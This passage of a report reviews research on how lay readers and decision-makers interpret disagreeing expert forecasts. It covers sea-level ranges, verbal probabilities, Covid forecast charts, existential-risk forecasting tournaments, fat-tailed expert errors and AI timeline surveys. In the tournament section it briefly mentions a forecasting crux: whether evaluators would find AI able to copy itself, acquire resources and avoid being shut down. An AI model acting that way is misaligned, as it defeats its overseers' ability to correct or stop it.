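| Width of the range | 23.3 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The best estimates did not differ significantly. When one expert said 10 inches and the other 40, the students' answers averaged 25, with a standard deviation of about 5. The standard deviation would have been about 15 if half of the students had sided with each expert, so most must have answered something near 25, a figure that neither expert had given.

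The students also had a $10 stake, which they doubled if their estimate was within 10% of the "true" value and lost otherwise. A student who thought that one of the two experts was exactly right should have bet on 10 or 40, because 25 would lose either way. The experimenters generated the true values from a normal distribution across the experts' range, so 25 was a good bet, but the students couldn't have inferred that from the two forecasts.

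In all three cases, the students' ranges were narrower than the 30 inches the experts' ranges covered together. They were narrowest when the experts' ranges met at 25. That was the only value both experts allowed, and the students seem to have concentrated on it, although it was at the edge of what each expert thought possible. If each expert considered every value in her range equally likely, a linear pool would give no extra weight to 25, and the result would be the same as if both had said "10 to 40".

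Students were least confident when the experts gave conflicting single figures. They also bid the most for insurance against losing their bet in that case, and the least when the experts shared a range. These patterns held when the analysis included only the first pair each student saw. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy suggested that people reduce conflicting figures to a range unless they see a range alongside them. The students' best estimates fit that idea, but their confidence doesn't, because conflicting figures lowered it even when students had no range to compare them with.

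At the end, the students saw all three pairs together and rated them on eight qualities, such as credibility, completeness and likely accuracy. The shared range got the best average rating on seven of the eight, and the conflicting figures got the worst. Ratings for the eighth quality, precision, did not differ significantly, although one pair consisted of exact figures and another of ranges 30 inches wide.

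Some students read that both forecasts came from the same climate model, while others read that they came from two different models. The experimenters also varied whether the forecasts used the same starting conditions. Neither detail significantly affected any answer. The models had made-up names that meant nothing to the students, so a fuller explanation might have worked better. Still, a report can't count on a brief note about methods to change how lay readers see a disagreement.

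### Overlap and balance

A follow-up experiment used answers from 937 people, mostly from a national online panel. Everyone saw the shared range and the two conflicting figures again, plus one of 30 pairs in which the experts gave different ranges. Each pair still spanned 10 to 40 inches overall, but the pairs differed in two respects.

The pairs of expert ranges differed in *overlap* and *asymmetry*. Two ranges could cross (such as 10 to 30 and 20 to 40), lie one inside the other (10 to 40 and 20 to 30), just touch (10 to 25 and 25 to 40) or leave a gap (10 to 20 and 30 to 40). These four pairs are all balanced around 25. The pair 10 to 35 and 35 to 40 is asymmetric because the midpoint of the second range is much further from 25 than the midpoint of the first.

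People's ratings depended mainly on whether the ranges overlapped. They rated ranges that crossed or nested about as favourably as a shared range, and ranges that touched or left a gap about as unfavourably as two conflicting figures. Asymmetry had no significant effect on the ratings, but it did affect people's estimates. Overlap had little effect on the estimates.

The likely reason is that the two tasks draw attention to different features of the forecasts. A reader can judge whether experts agree by looking for values that both accept, but to make an estimate she needs a centre, and an asymmetric pair has more than one. For forecasts of 10 to 35 and 35 to 40 inches, the average of the midpoints is 30, but the middle of the whole span is 25. When pairs were lopsided toward high values, people's best estimates were on average 4.8 inches below the average of the experts' figures, compared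 with 1.4 inches for balanced pairs. In this example, a shift of 4.8 inches would lower the estimate from 30 to about 25.

People may also have doubted the more alarming figures. When both experts said "10 to 40", the average participant raised the lower limit by 3.6 inches but cut the upper limit by 8.7. When one expert said 10 and the other 40, best estimates were 3.7 inches below the experts' average, compared with 2.2 inches when both gave the range. So in this larger sample, conflict moved estimates toward the lower forecast, which it had not done among the students. Climate scepticism doesn't seem to explain this, since people's beliefs about climate change did not predict their answers.

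Conflict affected confidence much less than in the first experiment. The difference in confidence between the shared range and the conflicting figures fell from half a point to 0.16 on the seven-point scale, and insurance choices no longer differed significantly. Conflict reliably lowered the experts' ratings when participants compared the pairs side by side, but it made little difference to how sure participants were of their own estimates.

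### When readers see two ranges as conflicting

The estimates near 25 fit a tendency that Smithson found in the study of IPCC wording, where readers tended to take the middle of a range. The midpoint's success rate was 75% when readers said what they thought the IPCC meant by a word like "likely", and about 81% when they said what the word meant to them. In all 25 of the study's samples, the midpoint also predicted best estimates better than the bookmaker's formula and one other formula. But the three formulas often give similar answers. For a range of 0.3 to 0.6, they give 0.43, 0.45 and 0.46, so a reader who answers 0.45 could be using any of them.

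People might not choose the midpoint if they saw the cases behind a range. Suppose a treatment clearly works for 45 patients out of 100, clearly fails for 15 and has an unclear result for the other 40. The success rate is then between 45% and 85%, with a midpoint of 65%. But someone who ignored the unclear cases would count 45 successes out of 60, or 75%. Smithson thinks people may ignore unclear cases when they observe outcomes themselves, but he has not tested this.

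Smithson's two measures of conflict, one based on the ranges' midpoints and the other on their limits, can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose that the experts give ranges from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$, with midpoints $m_1$ and $m_2$. For two experts, the measures simplify to

$$C_1=\frac{(m_1-m_2)^2}{4} \qquad C_2=\frac{(l_1-l_2)^2+(u_1-u_2)^2}{8}$$

| Experts' ranges | $C_1$ | $C_2$ |
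|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6, and 2 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 7, and 3 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 5, and 3 to 7 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly 2, and exactly 6 | 4 | 4 |

Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, asked 395 North American adults to compare pairs like these, using fictitious forecasts about either global warming or the Australian dollar. When the forecasts in one pair were identical and those in the other were nested with the same midpoint, 84% to 88% of participants saw more conflict in the nested pair. $C_1$ is zero for both pairs, so it misses conflict that most lay readers see.

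Neither measure predicted how people compared a nested pair with a crossing one, like those in the second and third rows. The crossing pair scores higher on $C_1$ and the two pairs tie on $C_2$, but 61.5% of participants saw more conflict in the nested pair. Smithson suggests that some people treat a difference in width as a disagreement in itself, because one expert claims to know more than the other. Adding a penalty for unequal widths made both measures fit the answers better.

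In the sea-level experiment, by contrast, people rated nested ranges about as favourably as a shared range. The two results are compatible because Smithson's participants had to choose one pair even if they saw only a slight difference. Context probably matters too. Smithson recalls advising a banking organisation whose staff decided that nested estimates should not count as disagreement.

His participants also didn't separate conflict from imprecision as sharply as the theory does. In every comparison, people who thought one pair agreed more were also more likely to call the other pair vague. Readers may therefore take "the experts disagree" to mean "the experts are unsure," or the reverse, unless the report shows the individual answers.

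### Two advisers who say "likely"

People combine forecasts differently when advisers use words instead of numbers. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) ran eight studies with 7,334 participants. People usually averaged numerical probabilities, but they were more likely to combine verbal ones into an estimate more extreme than either adviser's. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), a follow-up paper, gives an example from this work. When two advisers each said that a stock had a 60% to 69% chance of rising, most people concluded that the chance was 60% to 69%. When both advisers instead said "rather likely", many people concluded that a rise was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" lowered people's estimates in the same way.

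As with extremizing, going beyond the advisers' own forecasts makes sense only if the advisers have independent evidence, and readers can't tell whether they do from the choice between words and numbers. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, an article from Gaertig's university, says that participants probably didn't think a second verbal forecast added more new information than a second numerical one. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several other explanations and found strong support for none.

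Strueder and Windschitl describe earlier research finding that people often pay too little attention to whether their advisers are independent, even when the forecasts are numerical. A report that quotes six experts as saying "likely" may therefore leave readers more certain than any of the six. Giving the experts' numbers reduces this risk, but readers who average those numbers will be too cautious if the experts have separate evidence.

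### Ten forecasts or one summary

A report that presents forecasts from more than a few experts usually has to use a chart. During the Covid pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received weekly forecasts from more than 20 modelling teams. It published them individually, along with a summary based on their medians. In *Visual displays for communicating multiple uncertain forecasts*, Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025) tested how 309 American adults read ten of these forecasts, the summary, or both.

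Participants imagined advising friends who had to decide whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. The friends' limit was 300 new cases per 100,000 people. Participants gave a range they were 95% sure would contain the next week's number of cases, and then gave their advice. Those who had seen only one of the displays then saw both and answered again.

| First display | Average width of range at first | After seeing both | Advised school at first | After seeing both |
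|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 414 | 296 | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Summary | 256 | 403 | 49.0% | 47.1% |
| Both together | 305 | | 55.4% | |

People who saw only the ten forecasts gave wider ranges than those who saw only the summary, and they were the least likely to recommend school. Yang and colleagues attribute this to two forecasts with much higher upper limits than the rest, which were obvious on the chart of all ten but not in the summary. The difference in width was significant in a test that compares averages, but not in one based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme answers. A minority of participants with very wide ranges may account for most of the difference.

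Yang and colleagues conclude that the groups' judgments converged once everyone had seen both displays, because the remaining differences in width were not significant. But the average widths crossed, and the people who had started with the summary ended up with ranges about as wide as the other group's initial ones. Participants may have reacted mainly to whatever was new, but the answers varied so much that the final gap of 107 cases could also be due to chance. The advice barely changed, and the people who had started with the ten forecasts remained the most cautious. So the order in which a website shows a summary and its details may influence what visitors decide, even if they read everything.

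A second experiment, with 316 people and a question about flu vaccination, changed only the order of the ten forecasts on the chart. Participants' ranges had an average width of 657 when the order was random, 712 when the forecasts were sorted by best guess and 839 when they were sorted by width. Sorting by width made the outliers easier to notice. Once participants also saw the summary, the groups did not differ significantly. In every group, more than 90% had recommended vaccination at first, so the order affected how uncertain people thought the forecasts were but not their advice. Yang and colleagues recommend showing the separate forecasts and the summary together by default, because some visitors will never click through to the second chart.

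Showing every forecast doesn't always make readers see more uncertainty. In earlier research on hurricanes that Yang and colleagues review, people who saw separate storm paths perceived less uncertainty and expected less damage than people who saw a cone covering the possible paths. The results may differ because the hurricane charts showed each forecast as a single line, while the Covid charts gave each team's own range.

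The same review mentions a study in which experts who saw separate flood forecasts were more likely to wait before ordering an evacuation. The lay readers of the Covid forecasts, by contrast, became more cautious about sending a child to school. Both groups may have felt less sure and chosen whatever seemed the safer default, which for an official can mean avoiding a false alarm.

Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, compared charts of separate forecasts with charts showing only the envelope. When the forecasts were evenly spread, participants gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best with either kind of chart. When most of the forecasts clustered near one end, participants sometimes discounted the outlier.

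Averages across participants also hide different ways of reading a chart. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. Some relied on accidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two lines crossed. Two readers can therefore take different forecasts from the same chart, which would not happen if it showed a single pooled number.

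### Partial summaries

A chart with 40 lines is hard to read, but a single band hides how the forecasts differ. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Striking a Balance*, tested several designs between these extremes. They used real forecasts of US Covid deaths, made by 24 to 44 teams in each of five weeks, but told participants the forecasts were for an unnamed disease. Participants clicked on the chart to mark their best estimate and a range for the number of deaths four weeks later. They also rated how much they trusted the chart and, after seeing the outcome, how much it surprised them. The study used 14 measures in all, including five ratings of trust and six of effort.

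The most successful design showed eight forecasts. Software grouped the teams' forecasts into eight clusters by their final values, and the chart showed one forecast from each cluster, so an outlier in its own cluster stayed visible. The main results of the first experiment, which had 695 participants, are below.

| Display | Error of best estimate (pixels) | Reader's range contained the outcome | Surprise (0 to 100) |
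|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast | 93 | 52% | 47 |
| Eight selected forecasts | 78 | 60% | 38 |
| Confidence band | 96 | 37% | 53 |
| Shape of the distribution at each date (violin plot) | 97 | 30% | 58 |
| Average only | 97 | 16% | 57 |

(The percentages are what the fitted statistical model implies for a typical participant and week.)

Showing people eight selected forecasts instead of every forecast reduced the error by 16% and also reduced surprise. The increase from 52% to 60% was not significant. Zou and colleagues ran a second experiment with 389 new participants because they had added this design seven weeks after the others and the people who saw it were younger on average. The error was again lower, by 11%, although this was barely significant (p = 0.049). The reduction in surprise was almost as large as before and much more certain. Participants in the first experiment had also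 found the eight forecasts less tiring to read, but the second experiment did not confirm this.

People who saw only the average gave ranges little more than half as wide as those who saw every forecast, which explains why so few of their ranges contained the outcome. People who saw the confidence band gave ranges about as wide as those who saw every forecast, but placed them less accurately, so they missed the outcome more often. They may have stayed close to the band when the outcome was outside it.

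The choice of weeks probably favoured the eight selected forecasts. Zou and colleagues picked five weeks to vary the relationship between the forecasts and the outcome, and most of the forecasts came close to the outcome in only one of them. All of the designs worked well that week. A chart with one line per cluster gives a lone dissenter as much space as 20 teams that agree. That helps readers when the majority is wrong, but it could mislead them in a field where the majority is usually right. The experiment shows that readers can use disagreement to make better estimates, but it doesn't show how often a report should give dissenters equal space.

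Another design joined clusters across dates to show common paths. When more popular paths had darker lines, some readers took the darkest lines as the limits of their range, and readers' ranges contained the outcome less often than when people saw every forecast. With plain lines, readers' ranges contained the outcome more often but were 27% wider. Emphasising consensus therefore made people's ranges worse in these five weeks.

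### Whether disagreement costs trust

Admitting imprecision can make a forecast more credible, although organisations may hesitate to publish disagreement because they expect to lose credibility. Du and Budescu found in 2005 that people considered moderately imprecise financial forecasts more credible and more accurate than exact ones. People seem to want as much precision as the subject allows. They expect an exact figure for the share of newborns who will reach a certain age, because statisticians have good records, but an exact figure for next year's unemployment seems overconfident to them. The participants in the sea-level experiments may have preferred the shared range for the same reason.

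Conflict is different because readers have to explain why people with similar expertise reached different answers. Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2015 that people with less knowledge of a topic and weaker number skills were more likely to blame incompetence. People who knew more about the topic tended to suspect bias or conflicts of interest, while those with better number skills tended to attribute the disagreement to chance in the events themselves. Well-informed readers are therefore not necessarily more forgiving, and disclosing who funds the experts may reassure them more than listing the experts' qualifications.

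Participants in the sea-level experiments found conflicting figures less credible than a shared range, but none of the experiments included two experts who agreed on one figure. The experiments also don't show whether an organisation loses trust by publishing a disagreement it could have left out. The closest evidence on that comes from the Covid charts, where some people saw the differences between forecasts and others saw the same forecasts with the differences hidden.

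Zou and colleagues asked participants to rate each chart's accuracy, fairness, reliability, trustworthiness and understandability on seven-point scales. Most designs' ratings did not differ significantly from those of the chart of every forecast. In the first experiment, people found the violin plot somewhat fairer and easier to understand, but the second experiment didn't confirm either result. The chart of common paths with plain lines scored about a third of a point lower than the chart of every forecast on accuracy and trustworthiness, even though its readers' ranges contained the outcome more often. Zou and colleagues advise organisations that care most about trust to use a more condensed chart, partly because an earlier study found that people trusted such charts more. However, they describe their own trust results as mixed.

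Yang and colleagues asked people how confident they were in reading the CDC charts and how helpful the charts were. On a five-point scale, ratings were 0.2 to 0.4 points lower for the ten forecasts than for the summary, but none of the differences was significant. The questions were about the charts and the participants' own understanding, so the answers are only indirect evidence about trust in the forecasters. *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026) describes a similar split in research on uncertainty more generally. In some studies people trusted simple charts more, while in others showing the uncertainty helped them judge how much trust a forecast deserved.

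These results suggest that showing disagreement reduces lay readers' trust only slightly, if at all, at the moment they see it. They don't show how trust changes over months or years, as readers find out how the forecasts turned out, because no participant followed the same forecaster for long enough. People who saw the eight selected forecasts were less surprised by the outcomes, and Zou and colleagues think this could help build trust in the long run.

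## Forecasting tournaments and scored expert forecasts

When one scientist forecast that the sea would rise by 10 inches and another forecast 40, most students settled on an estimate near 25. Forecasters who already hold an opinion are much harder to persuade. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and paid them to try to change each other's minds about threats to humanity.

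### The 2022 tournament

Eighty participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions that resolve within a year or two. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar risks. Each person first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, which the organisers later merged. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

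Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and that the winners received cash. Because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuading others, forecasting smaller disasters and guessing what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

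| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

(For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that risk.)

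The agreement on natural causes suggests that experts don't give higher numbers for everything. Asteroid strikes have left a record over millions of years, while nobody has a comparable record for AI.

In the participants' first, private forecasts of extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, so the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But the superforecasters also lowered their estimate, which took them further from the experts' position, and the experts' final median was still about eight times as high. The average of the two medians fell from 3.25% to 1.7%. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the panel's estimate of the risk had roughly halved, although nearly all of the change came from the AI experts. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this change, since news about AI safety during those months could have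 had the same effect.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say the lack of movement in participants' forecasts would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

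The tournament's format may also help explain why months of written exchanges changed few minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply from teammates, who were mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore doesn't show that discussion can't change minds.

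In the same comments, one reader thought the 95% intervals around the extinction forecasts were narrow, and another pointed out that they showed only the sampling error of each group's median.

### AGI by 2050

The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Hadshar and the institute report these medians:

| AGI by | Superforecasters | Experts |
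|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

For 2050, the plain average of the two medians is 33%. Weighting them by the number of people in each group gives 27% to 29%, because about twice as many superforecasters as experts answered the question. That ratio was not chosen to reflect how much each group should be trusted. For 2100, the choice of weights hardly matters, since both groups think AGI is more likely than not and any average falls between 75% and 85%.

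On a related question, superforecasters and experts estimated when a system would be able to pass four specific tests, including a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Experts gave a median of 2046 and a range from 2029 to 2097. The medians are only 14 years apart, while the ranges are 85 and 68 years wide. If we treat both forecasts as normal curves, which is crude because the forecasts are lopsided, the difference between the groups accounts for about 8% of the variance of their linear pool. A pooled curve would therefore lose little here by leaving out the disagreement between the two groups, though it would still hide differences inside each group.

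Changing the definition also had a large effect. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as profound. Superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13% and experts at 25%. Both figures are lower than the tournament's for 2050, even though the survey allowed twenty more years. The survey also had more respondents, who had no money at stake, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

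### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive project with 22 people, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 "concerned" experts, whom the organisers found through staff at the project's funder and the effective altruism community. The participants read, held discussions online and met on video calls over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

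The question was the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovered, by 2100.

| Estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
| Average of the two medians | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of their odds | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Either pooled figure would misdescribe this panel. An estimate of 10% is half what the typical concerned participant believed and more than 80 times what the typical skeptic believed, and the geometric mean is one-sixth of that estimate. The median of all 22 answers would be no more stable. If the camps don't overlap, it lies halfway between the answers of the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant, and adding one person could move it to either answer. No pooled figure could represent expert opinion, because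 the organisers chose people who disagreed and included equal numbers from each camp.

The Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that the camps had misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most. A participant can't expect a crux to raise or lower her estimate on average. In one of the report's illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't, so the average weighted by those chances is still 25%.

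A crux is a question whose answer can be expected to bring two people's forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants who started 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only 1.2 points on average. According to Karger, the skeptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, though it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

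The deeper disagreement was about how quickly the world can change. Skeptics noted that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The average of those dates is 2247, about two centuries from either group's median.

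On some questions, though, the two camps gave similar forecasts. Skeptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and concerned participants put it at 88%. For a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, skeptics gave 30% and concerned participants gave 40%. A report could publish 89% for the capabilities question and lose almost no information, but it would need to give both camps' numbers for the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

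Even a huge disagreement may not affect the decision, as with the firm weighing a precaution. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance. Karger recommends working through a decision with each group's estimate to see whether the answer changes. He mentions Matt Clancy's analysis of whether scientific research does more good than harm, in which many results depended on whether Clancy used the superforecasters' figures or the experts'.

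### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is like ranking at about the 84th percentile of the field.

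This is good evidence for pooling, but the individual forecasters were weak competition. They beat neither a formula that assumed nothing would change nor one that extended the current trend. The median forecast probably beat the first formula but not the second. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued, which suits simple formulas.

AI progress surprised both groups. The first three rows below refer to language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

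| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Pooling the two groups' forecasts would barely have improved accuracy. For the olympiad, the groups' squared errors were 0.955 and 0.835. The squared error of their average forecast would have been 0.894, only 0.001 lower than the average of those two errors. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but both groups were wrong in the same direction.

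The same thing happened with climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The closeness of the two forecasts would have badly misled a reader who took $3.50 to $4.50 as the range of plausible prices.

### When averages of best guesses fail

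The tournament's record is for medians, and many of its questions asked for probabilities. Averages of experts' best guesses about quantities can do much worse. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should never combine experts' point estimates and should pool their probability distributions instead.

The figures behind this argument come from an earlier conference paper, Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), which used 40 panels of at least ten experts each. The experts made 10,189 forecasts of quantities from their own fields that researchers could check. Cooke measured each error as a share of the true value, so a forecast of 30 when the answer is 10 has an error of 2, or 200%. The errors were *fat-tailed*, meaning that extremely large ones occurred often enough to dominate any average.

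An average may never settle down, however much data is collected. For example, if you divide 1 by a random number between 0 and 1, half of the results are below 2, but one in a thousand exceeds 1,000 and one in a million exceeds a million. A thousand draws will typically include about one result above 1,000, and a million draws about one above a million. In each case, that single result adds at least 1 to the average. Collecting more data keeps bringing in values large enough to push the average up, while the median settles at 2.

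In Cooke's panels, averaging the experts' best guesses was barely better than picking an expert at random. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) covers a related set of 49 panels, in which the averaged guesses missed by 1,472 times the true value on average. The median of the linear pool missed by 3.8 times the true value, or 2.2 times when experts with better records on test questions got more weight.

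Those figures exaggerate how badly averaging usually performs, because dividing by a true value close to zero produces enormous errors. In one of the 40 panels, the average guess was about eight orders of magnitude from a tiny true value. In an earlier version of their analysis, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) put the improvement from using the linear pool's median at 29%, or 58% with weights. The two versions probably average the errors differently, which would show how much a few cases can affect the result.

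It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from asking experts for distributions. If three experts guess 10, 12 and 10,000, the average is 3,341. If each expert has a standard deviation of 2, the median of their linear pool is about 12.5. But the ordinary median of the guesses is 12, which can be calculated without distributions. Cooke's comparison changes both the information experts give and the formula for combining it, so it is stronger evidence against using the mean than against using point estimates.

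Cooke also concludes that larger panels make averaged guesses worse. His evidence is a weak correlation across panels that answered different questions, which doesn't show that adding an expert to a given panel would hurt. He found that the experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be better calibrated than the others in panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse in badly calibrated panels. Agreement in a report is therefore a good sign only if the reader already has reason to trust the panel.

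Other data look less extreme. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines more than 169,000 estimates in 73 data sets and finds fat tails throughout. Most are fatter than a normal distribution's but at most slightly fatter than those of a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than a normal one. Averages do converge for errors like these, but the mean may not be the best choice. The median of a large panel has 57% more variance than the mean if errors are normal, but half the mean's variance if they are double-exponential. The paper recommends averaging the mean and the median as a compromise.

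Fat tails also affect whether a reader should believe a value between two experts' estimates. In a comment on Cooke's paper, Bordley considers errors that follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. Suppose two experts estimate 10 and 40 inches, their errors are independent, and each has an even chance of being within 5 inches of the truth. Combining their estimates gives a probability curve with a single peak at 25 if the errors are normal, but two peaks, near 11 and 39, if the errors follow a Cauchy distribution. Each of those two peaks is 2.8 times as high as the curve at 25. In the Cauchy case, the reader should suspect that one expert is roughly right and the other has made a large mistake, and the average is one of the least likely values between the two estimates.

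### Where pooling has worked

The Covid forecasts that the CDC collected are a well-known example of successful pooling. The combined forecast of US deaths, which used the median of the teams' forecasts, was more accurate than most of them. Forecasters can give extreme numbers for deaths, just as they can for Cooke's quantities, but a single extreme forecast barely moves a median.

Pooled probabilities have also done well in geopolitical tournaments, where people forecast elections, protests or the price of gold. Karger says that crowds of ordinary people in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme funded by the US government, were as accurate as experts in some fields and perhaps more accurate. *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025) takes it as established that pooling improves such forecasts.

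Probabilities are safer to average because they can't go above 100%. If 19 people say 5% and one says 100%, the mean is still only 9.75%.

Feedback also matters. Covid teams saw new death counts every week and could correct their models, and superforecasters earned the title by being right on questions that resolved quickly. Forecasters of distant risks have had no such practice, and although probabilities can't exceed 100%, very small ones can still differ by huge factors. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction caused by AI by 2100, their median answer was 2%. After the same people saw the known probabilities of some rare events, it fell to one in 30 million. Some people in a follow-up chose the lowest figure on offer, so both medians may be unreliable. Pooling more such answers would only measure more precisely how people respond to a particular form of the question.

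### Whether the truth falls inside the range

A calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the truth one time in ten. The experts in Cooke's panels answered an average of about 14 test questions each, and a calibrated expert would miss four or more of 14 only about 4% of the time. Cooke's full test also checks how often the truth falls above and below the expert's median. He found that experts tended to err in the same direction, but some experts' ranges contained the truth much more often than others'.

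Whether pooling repairs ranges that are too narrow depends on the formula and on how far the experts share their errors. Suppose that the experts' central estimates miss the truth with a standard deviation of 2, but each expert claims a standard deviation of only 1. In a large panel with normal errors, the 90% ranges would contain the truth this often:

| Correlation between experts' errors | One expert | Quantile average | Linear pool |
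|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | nearly always | nearly always |
| 0.39 | 59% | 81% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 64% | 78% |
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% |

The 0.39 is the average correlation between experts in Cooke's panels, measured by where the truth fell within each expert's distribution. At that level, the linear pool's range is too wide and the quantile average's is too narrow. This is consistent with results from 49 scored panels, in which a statistical test rejected the quantile average far more often than the linear pool. The linear pool's range is more reliable because it reflects the disagreement that a pooled median hides.

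If all the forecasters underestimate the same trend, their pooled forecast will too, and no formula can widen a range to account for an error that everyone shares. The four AI results in the tournament illustrate this risk. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a three in 100,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about two in 1,000. But rapid progress in language models was behind all four, so they weren't independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four.

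### Events that happen once, or not at all

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risks badly, because accuracy feedback arrives slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Early results support this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports a correlation close to zero between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk, which gives readers little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%.

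More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%. A reader who trusts the two groups equally should raise the specialists' weight from 50% to 90% if the answer is yes, but lower it only to 48% if the answer is no, because both groups thought "no" far more likely.

The forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. If humanity survives AI until 2100, a reader who began with equal trust in the two groups should lower the experts' weight only from 50% to 49.3%. Someone choosing a pooling rule for that question has to rely on the rule's record on other questions that resolved soon enough to learn from.

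## Surveys of experts on AI timelines

Most of the widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from surveys of researchers. Turning researchers' answers into a headline date involves several choices about wording, curve fitting and pooling, and nobody can yet check those choices against the actual outcome.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series of these surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The headline estimate, based on 1,714 responses, was a 50% chance that such machines would be feasible by 2047.

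### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve rather than a single year. Half were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half were asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.

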